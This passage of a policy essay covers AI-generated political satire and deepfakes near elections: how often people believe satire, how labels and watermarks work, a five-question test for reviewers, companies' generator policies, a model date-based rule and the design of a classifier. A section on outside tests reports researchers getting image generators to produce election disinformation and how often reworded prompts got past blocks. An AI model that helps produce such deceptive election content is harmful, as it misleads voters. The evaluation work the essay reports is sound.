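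The August ruling is less convincing about realism. Lula was 80, and few viewers can have thought he had really beaten his opponents at football. Viewers can recognize a lifelike picture of an implausible event as a joke, but Mendonça concentrated on how lifelike the people looked. The Commission's guidelines are better on this point because they treat photorealism as relevant but not decisive.

### How often people take satire literally

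Most political AI content is easier to judge than the Reyes clip. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election and found that 78.3% were unrealistic, such as a candidate drawn as a superhero or a film villain. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative. In Brazil's local elections that year, most AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify, according to a Getulio Vargas Foundation study cited in The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026). The same article quotes a warning that users can no longer easily detect AI, so the proportion of difficult cases may have grown.

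A reviewer can therefore clear a lot of material quickly. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) mentions AI videos in which Spencer Pratt saves Los Angeles as Batman, which don't need fact-checking. It also mentions deepfakes that put Representative Thomas Massie in an invented three-way relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. Such a relationship is improbable but physically possible, so some people might believe the deepfakes.

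The best figures on how many people take jokes literally come from written satire. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) used a 2019 panel of Americans surveyed every two weeks for six months. Participants judged whether plain statements based on 48 popular satirical stories were true. On average, 7% answered "definitely true", and about 16% did so for the most widely believed claim. The average for falsehoods from other sources was 9%.

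Some of those answers were probably insincere. In a similar survey, about 4% of people chose "definitely true" for claims the researchers had invented, perhaps because the claims suited their party. Only a few per cent of people may therefore sincerely believe the average satirical claim, though the figures leave out those who thought a claim was probably true. The study's respondents saw no headline, picture or source, and many may never have seen the original joke. The study therefore doesn't show how people would react to the satirist's page, but it's a reasonable guide to what they believe when a joke is repeated without its original context.

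People's beliefs depended partly on their politics. The researchers turned a joke headline from *The Babylon Bee* about Representative Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, into the statement that she had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. About 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats said this was definitely true. People with more education or more interest in politics believed fewer falsehoods of all kinds, while age made no clear difference.

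Popularity is a bigger concern for reviewers because the satire that reaches the most people may also be the satire they are most likely to take literally. People generally believed satirical claims less than other false claims, but this difference disappeared once a story had about 50,000 likes, comments and shares on Facebook. The concern applies whether popularity makes jokes more believable or believable jokes become popular.

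If 7% of the Reyes clip's 500,000 viewers believed it, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the late release would move about 430 votes instead of 1,230. The clip would still have fooled 35,000 people, and a court might find that a reasonable viewer would have understood it was a joke.

Experiments with AI video suggest that a fake can influence people even when they recognize it as fake. Lu's *Fighting fake news with fake faces* tested deepfakes of Donald Trump taking back false statements about wind energy. The 1,346 participants saw a serious version, a cutting satirical one, a gently humorous one or a real video of Trump on another subject. All three fakes reduced belief in the false statements, although Scherer's *Lessons learned* reports that nearly 80% of participants recognized the video as fake. Viewers may have found the information convincing regardless of who delivered it.

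Far fewer people recognized the deepfakes in the Utah Valley University study mentioned earlier. The fake Trump may have been easier to spot because he contradicted himself. A voter who knows little about Reyes would not have that clue.

### What labels do to belief and to the joke

Labeling a story as satire seems to work well. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) found that people were less likely to believe or share labeled stories, and that they valued the warning. The drop in sharing is a drawback for a satirist who wants an audience, though some of the lost shares would presumably have come from people who thought the story was true.

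Labels that only describe how something was made can do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the message changed participants' views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A fake recording of Reyes is different because its force depends on her having said the words.

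Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, came closer to this situation. In one of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a fictional official apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control group, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and the average was −0.29. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect.

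Even people who believed the warning relied on the video. However, they were judging a fictional character, and some may have treated the confession as a clue in the story. The groups were also small. Clark and Lewandowsky question whether results from satirical deepfakes apply to serious ones, and their results from serious videos may likewise not apply to satire.

There is less evidence on whether a label ruins the joke. *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,808 people watched deepfake parodies of politicians talking about climate change. An AI disclaimer before the video affected whether people understood the parody and recognized it as one, and both were related to how much they enjoyed it. A label may spoil the surprise for people who would have got the joke anyway, but people who mistake the parody for a real speech miss the joke.

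Article 50(4) requires a maker to disclose only that the content is artificial. A viewer could see "AI-generated" on the Reyes clip and think it illustrated a real announcement. A label with the words "Parody: Reyes never said this" would make that mistake less likely.

### How satire loses its cues

Viewers may recognize the Reyes clip as a joke from the account name, the caption, the last line or the absurdity of the announcement. A change that removes one of these cues may leave others in place.

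| Cue | Cropped or trimmed | Translated | Forwarded as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name and caption | Usually lost | May remain | Lost |
| Punchline at the end | Easily lost | May stop being funny | Remains |
| "Parody" in a corner | Easily lost | May be unreadable | Remains |
| "Parody" across the speaker's chest | Remains | May be unreadable | Remains |
| Events that could not happen | Usually remain | Usually remain | Remain |

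A translated joke also reaches people who know less about its subject. Poulsen and colleagues point out that somebody unfamiliar with the events behind a satirical story is unlikely to notice what is wrong with it. Voters at home may know that Reyes has spent years campaigning for hospitals, but relatives abroad who receive a subtitled copy may not. A subtitler who didn't understand the last line may also translate it as another policy.

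Hidden marks do not solve this problem. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires companies that adopt it to make their marks withstand both ordinary changes, such as screenshots, and deliberate tampering. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that someone may still remove a mark and spread the unlabelled deepfake widely. Even a mark that survives may show only that AI made the file, which would not help a platform distinguish the satirist's post from the saboteur's copy.

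### Judging the copy that people see

The case for exempting satire is that its audience knows it isn't true. People who receive the trimmed Reyes clip don't know it's untrue, so the exemption should not cover that copy, even if the satirist meant no harm. Knowing the satirist's intention also doesn't help a reviewer judge the person who cut off the last line.

Satirists can reasonably object that this makes them answer for other people's misuse. Someone who dislikes a parody could remove the punchline, spread the edited version and report it to get the original banned. Satirists might respond by writing for the least attentive viewer. Deadpan humour would suffer most, because it works by letting the audience take it seriously for a while.

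Keeping decisions about a copy separate from decisions about the satirist answers most of this objection. A platform can remove the cousin's copy, leave the satirist's post alone and record nothing against the satirist's account. The Brazilian court did something similar with the football video. Its order covered Farias's own post and any unlabeled repost by him, but copies by other people would need a separate decision. The court also refused to order automatic blocking of matching files, because a broad block could catch legitimate criticism and journalism. Automatic blocking would carry the same risk for the Reyes clip, because the original and the trimmed copy differ by only a few seconds and matching software may treat them as identical.

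Courts and platforms should still consider intent when deciding whether to punish someone, and the person who deliberately removed the punchline most deserves a penalty.

This still leaves satirists with some of the burden. If the original's only sign that it is satire is a last line that is easy to cut, its copies are likely to lose protection, and the satirist loses some of the audience. But anyone who posts publicly can expect strangers to see the work, and putting "parody" across part of the picture takes little effort. It seems fair to encourage such labels throughout a campaign and to require them only for realistic clips in its last days, when a misleading copy would be hardest to correct.

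### A test in five questions

A reviewer can apply the following test to any one copy of a clip. A copy that fails loses the satire exemption, and the reviewer then applies whatever rule covers other deepfakes at that date, which may still allow it.

1. Does the copy make a claim that somebody could check, including a claim that a person said certain words? If not, it is exempt. If it does, go to question 2.
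2. Could a viewer who doesn't know the source take it for a real recording? If not, go to question 5.
3. Is there a clear cue inside the picture or sound that it is a joke? If not, it is not exempt.
4. Would the cue survive if someone cropped the edges or trimmed the beginning and end? If not, the copy is exempt only until the last days before the vote, when the poster must add a cue that would survive. In either case, go to question 5.
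5. If people believed the claim, could it affect whether, when, where or how they vote? If so, it is not exempt, whatever cues it has. Otherwise the result so far stands.

The fifth question covers false voting dates and fake withdrawals but not every claim that might influence a voter's choice, because a question that broad would cover nearly all political satire.

| Question | Reyes clip, satirist's post | Reyes clip, trimmed copy | Cartoon of Reyes padlocking a hospital | "Satire" with a wrong polling date |
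|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkable claim? | Yes, that she said it | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Could pass for real? | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| 3. Cue inside? | Yes, the last line | No | | Yes, the word "satire" |
| 4. Cue survives cropping? | No | | | Yes |
| 5. Affects whether or how people vote? | No | | | Yes |
| Result | Exempt until the last days | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |

The cartoon passes at once because it expresses an opinion about Reyes's health policy. If it had a speech bubble containing her promise, the reviewer would go on to questions 2 and 5 but would still exempt it, because nobody would mistake a drawing for a recording.

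In the last example, an AI copy of a newsreader announces that voting has moved from Sunday to Monday, with the word "satire" across the middle of the picture. The cue could hardly be clearer, but some people will miss it, and a viewer abroad may not be able to read it. If 1% of 500,000 viewers believed the announcement, 5,000 people might turn up a day late. Satirists would lose very little under this rule, because they could still make fun of the election authority, or announce that voting had moved to the 38th of November, a date nobody could act on.

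Before the 2016 American presidential election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. At least 4,900 phone numbers texted the number shown, though some senders may only have been curious. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. A reviewer using the five questions could withhold the exemption from his images without deciding whether he was joking.

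## Writing the rule for the AI generator

A company that receives the Reyes request has the prompt, the account's history, the date, a rough location and any photograph the user uploads. It can usually work out which real person the user means, but it can't know when or where the user will post the clip, or who will watch it.

The name in a request and the user's apparent location are both unreliable. A user can upload Reyes's photograph without naming her, and another Ana Reyes may want a birthday video. The user may be abroad or hiding their location, so a dated rule should use the dates of the election Reyes is standing in, wherever the request comes from.

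The more clips people make in advance, the fewer a dated block stops. Suppose 40% of the deceptive clips posted in the last three days before a vote were made before those three days. A company that blocked every request for such clips during the three days would stop only the other 60%. If half of the people it refused then found another tool, the block would stop only 30%. The 40% is invented, and the real share would probably rise once saboteurs knew the dates.

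No company's rule reaches downloaded models. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) argued that commercial tools were still the right ones to test, because ordinary users post most misleading political content and the average user lacks the knowledge or hardware to adapt a downloadable model. They acknowledged that better models and home computers could change this.

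### What six companies allow

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans using OpenAI's products to interfere with an election, discourage voting or deceive people about the origin of AI content. It also bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, though campaign staff may use the tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. But OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, as Bernard points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). A campaign worker who reads both the policy and the safeguards will not know which to follow.

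On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI added a rule under which requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that may discourage voting, produce a cartoon. The company gave no end date for the rule.

Google was vaguer. On 9 September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images" but did not describe them. A satirist can't tell from this whether Google's tools will generate the Reyes clip.

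Anthropic makes no models that generate images, video or audio, so its rules would apply to the clip's script. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) bans deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political discourse, and misleading information about voting. Anthropic tested two of its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. The Reyes request would be hard to classify as harmful or legitimate, because a satirist and a saboteur could send the same words.

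Meta (2026) announced the clearest date-based rule, but it covers advertising. Meta said it would block new political ads in the final week of the American campaign because there might not be time to contest new claims. An ad could still run if at least one person had seen it before then. This defines "new", which Brazil's court did not do, but a campaign could pay to show an ad once beforehand and save it for the final week. Bernard found nothing in Meta's statement about safeguards for its own AI generator.

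He also found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes the chatbot and image tool Grok. The company can restrict images of real people. *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* (Valverde, 2026) reported that xAI stopped Grok from turning pictures of real people into nudes after pressure from regulators.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The ban applies all year, even to images that users keep private, and has no exemption for satire. Taken literally, it depends on the user's intent, which Midjourney has no way of knowing. It forbids a cartoon of Reyes if the satirist hopes to turn voters against her, but may allow the same cartoon if the satirist only wants a laugh.

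| Company | Realistic fakes of candidates | Satire | Questions about voting | What depends on a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned if deceptive | Some room for illustration and social commentary | Data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, in the US | Cartoon rule began two weeks before the midterms, with no end date |
| Google | Unspecified limits on misleading images | Not addressed | Official data and Democracy Works | Limits announced eight weeks before the midterms, with no end date |
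| Anthropic | Makes no images, video or audio | Not addressed | Banner linking to TurboVote, run by Democracy Works | No generation rule |
| Meta | Nothing announced for its generator | Not addressed | Notices linking to official sources | Freeze on new political ads in the last week |
| xAI | No clear policy | No clear policy | No clear policy | Nothing announced |
| Midjourney | Banned if meant to influence an election | No exemption | Not addressed | Nothing |

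### Earlier attempts

In March 2024, almost eight months before the American presidential election, Midjourney stopped users from making images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its chief executive, David Holz, called the block temporary. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that a request for the two men shaking hands at the beach produced a warning about a banned prompt, and a second attempt produced an "abuse alert". Holz did not explain exactly what had changed, and some users complained about that.

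Holz admitted that he didn't want to spend his time policing political speech. Blocking two names suits a company in that position because no one has to judge what is deceptive. But the block stops harmless images, such as a handshake, as well as deceptive ones, such as a fake arrest, and it doesn't protect candidates lower down the ballot. Holz also expected determined users to move to tools they could adapt to imitate a specific person, which he thought would work better than his own.

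OpenAI refused to generate images of real people throughout 2024. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the election ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz. The number shows that demand was high, but it's a poor measure of how much deception the refusals prevented, because it includes jokes and repeated attempts by the same people and leaves out whatever those people then did with another tool.

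In March 2025 OpenAI loosened the rule. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour there, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company would let anyone its models could depict join an opt-out list, rather than decide for itself who was important enough to protect. Jang argued that broad refusals feel safe because nobody counts the harmless jokes and ideas they prevent.

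Her argument is good, but an opt-out list suits elections poorly. Reyes could use it to escape all satire for as long as she liked, and a first-time candidate for a town council might never hear of it. The list also applies the same way in March as on the night before the vote.

### What outside tests found

Greene and colleagues ran the most useful test for rules that depend on dates, because they repeated it every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024. They used a language model to turn 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 requests for photographs, then sent the same 400 requests to three image tools each week.

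Stability AI blocked almost none of the requests until late October. About two weeks before the election, it began blocking about 64% of them, 85 times the previous week's rate. The stricter treatment ended about two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's stated policy, so users faced what looked like a temporary rule with unpublished start and end dates.

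The requests came from ordinary news stories, such as Walz campaigning around the country. During the strict weeks, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets, so a great many of its refusals were probably mistakes. But it was consistent, and when it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a reworded version 96% of the time, compared with 25% for OpenAI.

OpenAI blocked 15% to 20% of requests in most weeks, with no change near the election. It also rewrote requests before making the picture, so that "Tim Walz" became an unnamed male politician. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name, so a request could succeed and still produce a picture that was useless as a deepfake. The third tool, StarryAI, blocked no requests.

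Other researchers have tried to obtain deceptive images directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reports that 41% of 160 tests on four generators in early 2024 produced election disinformation. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%. Greene and colleagues cite a second report by the Center that year, in which about half the tests on Midjourney produced misleading images of Biden or Trump.

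Rules about candidates miss fakes that support a false claim of fraud without showing a famous face. For example, in June 2026 PolitiFact (2026) debunked an AI image of somebody stuffing ballot boxes in California. In an earlier test, carried by Connecticut Public (2024), NPR got Grok to make images in the style of surveillance footage from ballot drop boxes. One expert NPR interviewed said a user could fix the visible flaws with ordinary design software before posting.

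The problem persisted this summer. AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them* summarizes a Brennan Center study in which the leading chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but image generators from the same companies made fake evidence for those claims on request. OpenAI introduced its cartoon rule about two months later.

OpenAI's own results look much better. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, only 0.35% of political requests designed to break the rules resulted in the user seeing a forbidden image. But OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, which may be narrower than an outside researcher's definition of election disinformation. The card also doesn't report how often harmless political requests were wrongly blocked, so readers can't judge how much the safeguards behind the low figure also block satire.

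### Between allowing and refusing

Unlike those who handle the clip later, the company that runs the generator can change it before anyone else has it. Several responses use this advantage.

**A cartoon style** keeps the opinion but removes the realism that makes a fake convincing. It also fits the decision by Brazil's court in September to exclude caricatures from its definition of a deepfake. It does little against a false polling date, which is as misleading in a cartoon's speech bubble as when a realistic newsreader says it, and OpenAI's bans on election interference also apply to cartoons. Sound is harder to handle, because the closest equivalent for a cloned voice is one that obviously isn't Reyes's, which would ruin many impressions.

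**A label inside the video frame** survives forwarding, but it only works if viewers notice it. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) says the words "AI Generated" in the bottom right-hand corner of the Republican deepfake of James Talarico are so small that many voters might miss them. A generator can put larger words across the speaker's chest, but someone with another AI tool may still be able to remove them, and they will get in the way of film-makers who have an honest use for the clip.

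A platform can use provenance data to learn in November that a user made a clip in August as satire. The industry standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, which OpenAI now uses too, can survive a screenshot but carries less information. Guan and colleagues point out that a detector that only identifies a clip as AI-made doesn't reveal when or why it was made.

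One proposal is for the tool to hide a signed identifier in each image it makes, so that investigators can trace a harmful post to the user who requested the picture. The sturdier watermarks in this proposal, which spread a faint pattern of noise over the image, hold 32 bits. Sixteen bits are enough for a date, since they can number 65,536 days (about 179 years), and the other 16 could hold a code for the tool and the user's declared purpose. Alternatively, the bits could point to a record that the company keeps, but somebody would then have to be available to answer enquiries at any time, including the Saturday night before a vote.

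The declared purpose is weak evidence, because a saboteur can declare "satire" as easily as a satirist can. The declaration would still help with the Reyes clip, because the trimmed copy would carry the satirist's statement that it was a joke. The public record should not include the user's name, since a government could use it to find people who mock its candidates.

**A warning about local dates** would help people who intend to obey the law, though it wouldn't deter a saboteur. A user who asks for a realistic clip of a Brazilian candidate could learn immediately when the 72-hour ban begins. The warning would also reach someone who makes a clip in June and plans to post it in October. The companies already obtain election dates to answer voters' questions, so the extra cost should be small.

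**A pause** is quick and easy to reverse. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video tool Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). A company could do the same for Reyes if fakes of her suddenly multiplied. Like Midjourney's block, a pause stops harmless requests too, so it should have an end date from the start.

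**Human review** lets someone ask the satirist what the clip is for, but the volume of requests makes it difficult. OpenAI's 250,000 refusals, which involved only five politicians in one country, come to about 8,300 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 52 people working eight-hour days. Review is practical only for a small group of requests in the final few days.

### One rule all year, dated rules or no rule

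The reasons for keeping the same rule all year are largely practical. Satirists can learn it once, testers can check it at any time, and a saboteur gains nothing by making a clip early. Because of Stability AI's sudden change, a tester who reported in mid-October 2024 that its tool was permissive would have been wrong a week later. But a constant rule strict enough for the last night before a vote blocks jokes for the rest of the year, and one loose enough for satire allows a realistic hospital announcement at 11 p.m. on the Saturday.

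Supporters of rules tied to dates can point to the earlier estimate, in which the late clip moved 12 times as many votes as the early one. A short strict period also restricts satirists less than a permanent one. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the researcher João Victor Archegas objects that companies would find it difficult to make a separate version of a model just for an election. That is a serious problem if the rule has to be trained into the model. A company might avoid it with a system like OpenAI's for images, in which separate models check the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image against the company's policies. The company could then change the written policy for four days without changing the image model.

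Others would leave the matter to platforms, which have context that the generator lacks and can act on clips from any tool and any date. Platforms also have better-developed arrangements for removing content. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser told Courthouse News that Brazil's electoral court can get content removed in an hour or two, helped by agreements with social media platforms since 2018, but had no such relationship with OpenAI.

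Neisser nevertheless thinks Brazil has put too much of the burden on platforms. In The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*, he asks how anyone can expect Instagram to detect fakes that users, courts and even the federal police struggle to identify. A messaging service that can't read its users' messages is in an even worse position. Platforms need marks and watermarks that only the generator can supply reliably, so leaving everything to platforms would make their job harder.

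The best rule for a generator depends on the kind of fake. A permanent ban suits fake withdrawals and false voting dates, even though they do nearly all their harm late in the campaign. A realistic newsreader announcing the wrong polling day has almost no honest use in August, and a saboteur could make the clip then and keep it until November. The ban therefore blocks little honest use and removes any advantage from planning ahead. The earlier calendar, which started this rule when postal ballots went out, works better for platforms. A dated rule makes more sense for the hospital clip, which has real value as satire for months.

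### A model rule

The following rule is for a company that makes images, audio and video. "Realistic" means that a viewer who doesn't know the source could mistake the content for a real recording. "Candidate" means anyone on the official list or, before nominations close, anyone who has publicly announced that they are standing.

1. **Voting information, all year.** Refuse content that gives a false date, place or method of voting, and realistic content that falsely announces a withdrawal or a cancelled election. Check the claim against the election authority's records. A joke label makes no difference.
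2. **Scenes of fraud or intimidation, all year.** Draw invented scenes of ballot tampering, or of threats to voters or officials, in a cartoon style.
3. **Realistic content in which a candidate says or does something invented.**
   - *More than 14 days before the polls close:* make it with a readable "AI-generated" label in the corner. Show the user any legal dates that apply where the candidate is standing.
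   - *From 14 days to 78 hours before the close:* make it with a statement such as "Not real: Reyes never said this" across the middle of the picture throughout. For audio, put a spoken notice at the beginning and end.
   - *From 78 hours before the close to 24 hours after it:* offer a cartoon version, or an obviously different voice. A trained reviewer may approve a realistic version with the central statement for satire or news.
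   - *After that:* return to the corner label, unless a run-off is less than 14 days away.
4. **Caricature and impossible events.** Allow them on any date, subject to clause 1.
5. **Equal treatment.** Apply the same rule to every candidate, whether the content flatters or harms them.
6. **Corrections.** Let anyone add "false" or an explanation to an existing fake.
7. **Provenance.** Attach a signed record of the creation time, the tool and the declared purpose, and add a watermark that carries or leads to the same facts. Leave out the user's name.
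8. **Notice and appeal.** Publish the exact times of each period at least 30 days ahead or, for a snap election, as soon as the authorities set the date. Tell a refused user which clause applied and when it ends. During the strictest period, answer appeals within two hours.

Clause 5 avoids favouring flattering fakes, a bias that was one reason California's law failed. Without clause 6, an automatic check on uploads might stop a newspaper from stamping "false" on a fake it wants to debunk. The 14-day period in clause 3 is longer than the dangerous period for posting because some people will make their clips a week or so before they post them.

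### The Reyes request on four dates

Suppose the satirist asks for the 20-second hospital announcement, says it is satire, and includes the last line that reveals the joke. The polls close at 21:00 on Sunday 8 November.

| Date of request | What the satirist gets | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 August, 90 days before | Realistic clip with a corner label and a note of the legal dates | Somebody trims it and posts it in November |
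| Thursday 29 October, 10 days before | Realistic clip with "Not real: Reyes never said this" across the middle | Somebody paints out the words with another tool |
| Saturday 7 November, one day before | Cartoon version, or a marked realistic one if a reviewer approves it | A saboteur uses a downloaded model instead |
| Monday 9 November at noon, the day after | The same as on Saturday, until 21:00 | The joke is late |

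In August nominations haven't closed, so the rule covers Reyes only because she has already announced that she is standing. A saboteur who copied the satirist's request would get the same clip. If the trimmed copy appears on 7 November, a platform that reads the watermark can identify the video as artificial, three months old and declared as satire. The cousin's messaging service may get none of this information, which leaves the most harmful of the four original settings largely unprotected.

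Using the larger statement all year instead of the corner label would narrow this gap, but every realistic parody of a candidate would then carry it, including those nobody misuses. Whether that is worth it depends on how many people make their clips early. Suppose that, of the clips posted in the last three days, 60% were made in those days, 20% earlier in the last two weeks and 20% before that. If nobody changed tools or removed a mark, and reviewers approved no exceptions, the model rule would turn the 60% into cartoons, put the larger statement on the next 20% and leave the last 20% with a corner label. If the early share were nearer half, the larger statement should apply from the day nominations close.

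At noon on the day after the vote, the strict period still has nine hours to run. It is aimed at fake concession speeches, but it also applies to the hospital joke. If Reyes faces a run-off on 22 November, the corner label doesn't return at 21:00 on Monday, because the run-off is already less than 14 days away. Instead, the satirist would get a realistic clip with the large statement until 15:00 on Thursday 19 November, and after that would get cartoons again.

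## Building a classifier that takes date, place and audience as inputs

To apply the model rule, software has to determine whether a clip is realistic and whether it shows a candidate saying something they never said. It also needs the time remaining before the polls close, which doesn't depend on the clip. The classifier's developers must decide where in the system to supply that information.

### Three designs

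The traditional design is a classifier trained on fixed labels. People sort thousands of clips into "deceptive" and "not deceptive" under a written policy, and the program learns which features separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier infers the policy from the labeled examples without being given its text, so changing the policy means retraining. However, the classifier is fast and cheap to run.

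If moderators allowed the Reyes clip in August and blocked it in November, the training data contain the same file with opposite labels. A classifier that receives only the file would learn to score it at about 0.5, which is too uncertain to guide a decision in either month. Its builders can add "days until the vote" as an input, but they then need many labelled examples from the last days before elections, which are few each year.

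A policy-reading classifier takes the written rule, the clip, the date and the facts about the post, and returns a decision with reasons. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. Both accept only text, so another model would first have to turn the Reyes clip into a transcript and a description of the picture.

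In the remaining design, a model that isn't given the date scores how likely the clip is to deceive someone. Ordinary code then uses the election, the time left before the vote and the kind of fake to look up a threshold in a rule table, and compares the score with that threshold.

Suppose that on Wednesday 4 November a court postpones Reyes's election by a week. With a rule table, someone changes the time the polls close and every threshold moves with it. If the platform has stored the scores, it can also reconsider every clip already online without running the model again. It needs to do this whenever a stricter period begins, because Wednesday's clips are still up on Thursday. A policy-reading classifier needs the new date in its instructions and has to judge each clip again. A fixed-label classifier with a "days until the vote" input can handle a new polling day, but a new rule requires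 retraining. If the company extended the strict period from three days to seven, people would first have to relabel the examples from the added days.

An ambiguous rule affects each type of classifier differently. Brazil's ban on "new" synthetic content, for example, has at least three possible interpretations. Labellers would each choose their own, and a fixed-label classifier would learn a mixture that nobody intended. A policy-reading classifier might interpret the rule differently for two similar clips, though its written reasons could expose the inconsistency. A rule table cannot run until someone decides whether "new" refers to when the content was made or when it was first published. This is inconvenient, but it means a person settles the question before the campaign. The table doesn't help with vague words about content, such as "realistic", because the scoring model still has to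 interpret them.

The model rule also requires the company to tell a refused satirist which clause applied and when it ends. A fixed-label classifier supplies only a label or a score. A policy-reading classifier writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. So the satirist might get a fluent explanation that is wrong. A rule table can accurately report that the score was 0.30, the threshold was 0.14 and the strict period ends at 21:00 on Monday, but it can't explain why the classifier gave a score of 0.30.

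### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a clip deceives, *H* the harm of letting a deceptive clip through and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the clip has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Only the ratio of *H* to *C* matters, so *C* can be set at 1. By the earlier estimate, the hospital clip changes about 12 times as many votes one day before the election as it does 90 days before. If *H* is 0.5 at 90 days before, it is about 6 at one day before.

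| Days before the vote | Votes moved | *H* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 400 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1,230 | 6 | 0.14 |

Suppose the model scores the trimmed copy at 0.7, and the satirist's post at 0.3 because the caption and account name make the joke easier to recognize. These scores stay the same as the vote approaches, but the threshold falls. The trimmed copy is just above the threshold 90 days before the vote and far above it on the last day. The satirist's post stays up until about three weeks before the vote, when the threshold falls below 0.3 and the post needs a clearer cue to bring its score down.

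The estimate supplies the factor of 12 but not the starting value of *H*. Someone who thinks a missed deception does five times as much harm as a wrongful block at 90 days would get thresholds of 0.17 at 90 days and 0.016 on the last day. The second threshold would block almost any realistic clip of a candidate just before the vote. The starting value is a political judgment, and a company should publish it. *C* may also change: if it doubles on the last day because the satirist has no time to appeal, the threshold is 0.25 instead of 0.14.

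The operator can also label a clip. Suppose labelling a harmless clip does 0.1 units of harm, and a label removes 60% of the harm from a deceptive one, close to the effect of the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment. Labelling is better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6*H*), and blocking is better than labelling when *p* exceeds 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4*H*). Ninety days before the vote, the operator would label from 0.25 and block from 0.82. On the last day, it would label from 0.03 and block from 0.27. It would label the trimmed copy in August instead of blocking it, but would still block it the night before the vote.

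### What has to be calibrated

The formula works only if *p* is a real probability, meaning that about 30% of clips scored 0.3 turn out to be deceptive. A classifier can rank clips correctly while all its scores are too high or too low, and a threshold of 0.14 then blocks the wrong number of clips. Measuring the share of deceptive clips among those scored near 0.14 to within three percentage points takes about 500 labelled clips, and a company would need to repeat the check for each language and for both audio and video.

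The share of clips that are deceptive may also change as the vote approaches. Suppose it is 1% in summer and 5% in the last week. The odds that a clip is deceptive then rise by a factor of about 5.2. A clip that had a 10% chance of being deceptive in summer (odds of 1 to 9) would have a chance of about 37% in the last week, provided that deceptive and harmless clips still look as they did in summer. The date therefore affects the probability as well as the threshold. This correction should be a separate step after the content score, since the clip itself hasn't changed.

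Showing a model labeled examples can improve its probabilities. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compared a model's judgments of posts with and without five similar labeled posts as examples. For a model called Jev, the examples improved both the ranking and the quality of the probabilities. Examples for election clips should be labeled for deception, not with past decisions to block or allow, because those decisions depended on the date.

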